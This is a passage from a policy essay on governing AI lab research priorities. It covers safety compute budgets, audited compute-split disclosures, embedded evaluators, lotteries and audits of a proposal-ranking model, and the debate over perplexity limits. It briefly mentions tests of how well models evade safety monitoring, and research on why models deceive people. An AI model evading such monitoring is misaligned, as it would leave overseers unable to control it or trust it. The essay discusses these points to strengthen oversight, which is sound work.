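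Publication wouldn't stop honest safety research from advancing capabilities either. In its own modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of compute for safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% for capability research, doubling the 5% that the rule allows. Gan finds little downside to committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how productive safety research is, except where safety work also advances capabilities.

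A looser version would move resources only when there is evidence of danger. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes setting risk thresholds for automated AI research. If a company crossed one, policy would encourage it to move resources from the risky work to either making research automation safer or spreading existing AI more widely. A company could choose the second option without improving its safety research.

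Any budget reserved for safety research needs to specify the total it is a share of and a minimum for each quarter, as OpenAI's 20% pledge showed. A budget also doesn't determine which safety projects are chosen, so a ranking model that scores measurable work higher could still fill every safety slot with benchmark projects.

### Publishing the split

Outsiders can't tell whether a company keeps to a safety budget unless they can see how it uses its chips. Dean and Larsen want each company to log every job that runs on its chips, with details including the chip-hours, the code and data, and who or what started it. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

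In Dean and Larsen's first example, 66% of compute goes towards capabilities, with 64% for capability research and 2% for customer traffic that feeds training. In their second example, where the company is deliberately slowing down, capabilities get 20%. Customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for other research, which includes safety research, rises from 4% to 11%. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by a year. They say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

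Classifying jobs is the hard part, because whether a job counts as capability research depends on its purpose and on what the company later does with the results, and neither can be determined by monitoring the chips. A company under pressure to show a low figure would have reason to interpret every borderline case in its favour. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure.

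An error of 6% would hardly matter when checking a fall from 66% to 20%, but it would matter more for safety research, which gets a much smaller share. If the 6% is a fraction of all compute, it is larger than the 4% that other research gets in the first example, and more than half of the 11% in the second. The same audit could therefore confirm that a company had cut capability research without showing whether safety research had gained anything.

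One proposed check would help reveal capability research that a company had classed as something else. Each report would describe a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that the company had classed as not advancing capabilities, with larger projects more likely to appear. If 10% of the compute under that label really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 96% of the time. If the share were only 5%, the figure would be 79%. Readers would still have to recognise the misclassified project from the company's own description, which is harder when the work has some real safety benefit.

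To deter false reports, Dean and Larsen would also have companies publish the figures first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 law covers, and later in a form that carries real legal liability, such as financial disclosures. Dean and Larsen expect that chief executives and boards would then want to check the numbers themselves.

A company could also raise its published share without doing better research, by choosing safety projects that use a lot of compute.

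### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs audited figures of this kind, because a company can evade almost any rule by using chips that nobody monitors. An auditor therefore has to establish that the chips it can see are doing what the company says and that there are no others, both of which are difficult from outside.

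Anthropic said in September 2026 that it planned to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how compute is divided. In October it gave six METR staff employee-like access.

Besides the published split, people with that access could read the proposals that a ranking model rejected, compare its scores with staff opinions, and test whether changing only a plan's stated purpose changes its score. A company probably wouldn't publish this material, since a ranked list of its unexplored ideas would be very useful to a rival.

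The same secrecy limits what evaluators can tell anyone else. In its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. But Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's account, had several plausible interpretations.

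The company can also decide what evaluators look at, as Anthropic did when it dropped the division of compute from METR's assessment. Publishing the agreed scope in advance, along with any later changes, would at least make such a decision visible. Evaluators with a legal right to the figures would be in a stronger position than those who depend on the company's permission.

### Changing how the queue works

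A laboratory can also reserve some places in its ranking for ideas whose value is especially uncertain, whether they concern safety or capabilities. Safety research would benefit because the ranking model has so little information about it, and nobody would have to decide what counts as safety. However, this works only if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and researchers might learn to write vague proposals because they look more uncertain than precise ones.

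A lottery needs no such estimate. Staff or a model can remove the clearly weak proposals, fund the clearly strong ones and draw lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand already draws lots among eligible proposals for one of its smaller grants, and the Swiss National Science Foundation does so when reviewers can't separate proposals near the cut-off. Their experience shows that a lottery is workable, but it is much weaker evidence that lotteries find better research. Testing that would take years of comparing projects chosen in different ways.

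Drawing lots makes most sense where judgement adds little. The safety researchers who took part in TASTE agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, so for many pairs a coin toss would have done nearly as well. But even weak judgement can improve the selection. If the laboratory in the worked example gave 20 places to its highest-ranked safety proposals, their average true value would be about 0.65. The average would be 0.42 if the 20 were drawn at random from the best-ranked 100, and zero if they were drawn from all 500.

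In an AI laboratory, a team could also easily fill the draw with hundreds of proposals written by agents, a problem that public funders mostly don't face. The laboratory would have to limit the number of entries from each team, or draw a team first and then one of its proposals.

A model that ranks research proposals cannot be trained on the results of the ones it rejects, because they are never run. AstraZeneca's frank review of its failures had a similar limit, since it covered only drugs the company had chosen to develop. A laboratory could collect the missing results by running a random sample of rejected proposals.

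The price depends on how many proposals it rejects. In the worked example it rejects 900 out of 1,000, so a 5% sample is 45 experiments, about 25 on safety and 20 on capabilities. The laboratory would otherwise run only 100, so the sample would add 45% to its compute bill. In general,

extra compute = 5% × (proposals rejected ÷ proposals accepted)

if all experiments cost the same. A laboratory that runs half of its proposals would pay 5% extra, while one that runs 1% would pay almost 500%. A fixed percentage of rejected proposals therefore becomes unaffordable as ideas get cheaper, which is also when the ranking is most biased.

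The laboratory could use the sample to estimate roughly how many good ideas it was missing. The 900 rejected proposals include about 48 of the 50 most valuable safety ideas and 11 of the 50 most valuable capability ideas. On average, the sample would contain 2.4 of these safety ideas and 0.5 of the capability ideas, and multiplying by 20 would give an estimate of each total. One round isn't enough for a reliable estimate. About nine times out of ten, the sample would contain between zero and four of the safety ideas, so the estimated total could be anywhere from 0 to 80.

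Giving the audit 5 of the existing 100 places would be more practical. This would lower the average true value of the laboratory's experiments by about 4% and produce 45 results after nine rounds, or about two months if the rounds are weekly. The ranking model could also train on these results, which would give it some evidence about safety proposals it had ranked low. The audit has to select rejected proposals at random, because a manager who picked promising ones would add their own bias. The main weakness is that some safety experiments end without a clear result, and running more of them doesn't change that.

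Recording when people overrule the model takes almost no effort, but the record is easy to misread. If managers accept 95% of its rankings, the rankings may be good, or the managers may be deferring to the model, as Herdagdelen and colleagues' analysts deferred to their agent. To tell the difference, the laboratory could have managers judge a random selection of proposals before they see the model's scores. If they agree with the model much less often when they decide first, the low rate of overrides mostly reflects deference.

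### Choosing a better headline measure

A company's overall measure of success also affects which experiments look worth running. OpenAI and Anthropic's disagreement in late 2026 about a measure for limiting AI progress illustrates how a single number can redirect research.

The measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

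loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's perplexity figures and argued that companies should use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Companies would commit not to cross agreed limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specific milestone.

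Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but said it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind Kaplan's argument. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had nearly the same loss (0.902 to 0.904) but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

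*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that such a limit would give companies that wanted to keep advancing a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, despite that method's own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so the limit would probably push research further towards tasks that can be scored. A ranking model told to improve capabilities without lowering perplexity would make the same shift, without anyone having decided that checkable tasks deserved more compute.

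In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open models (those anyone can download) with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, especially if companies put all their effort into methods the limit still allows.

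Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit would help despite its weaknesses. They note that Pachocki had already listed advances outside pre-training among the measure's problems, and that companies could game it. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would probably notice blatant tricks, and later versions of the limit could cover other kinds of training. Ajeya Cotra of METR also called perplexity "a natural metric to track", according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so perplexity alone would not have shown nearly all of the company's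 progress in that time.

According to Faisal, Kaplan's alternative would combine a capability score for finished models, tests of how well those models can evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several measures makes it harder to advance by neglecting what a single measure would leave out. The combination also scores one part of safety research, the work on monitoring.

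Pachocki's milestone could do more for safety research than the choice between perplexity and another capability measure. If a company can't train its next model until it has made enough progress on monitoring, safety research becomes the quickest route to better models. Even a ranking model optimised only for speed could then rank some safety proposals first. But it would favour proposals that help the company reach the milestone, so work on a theory of why models deceive people might still have to wait.
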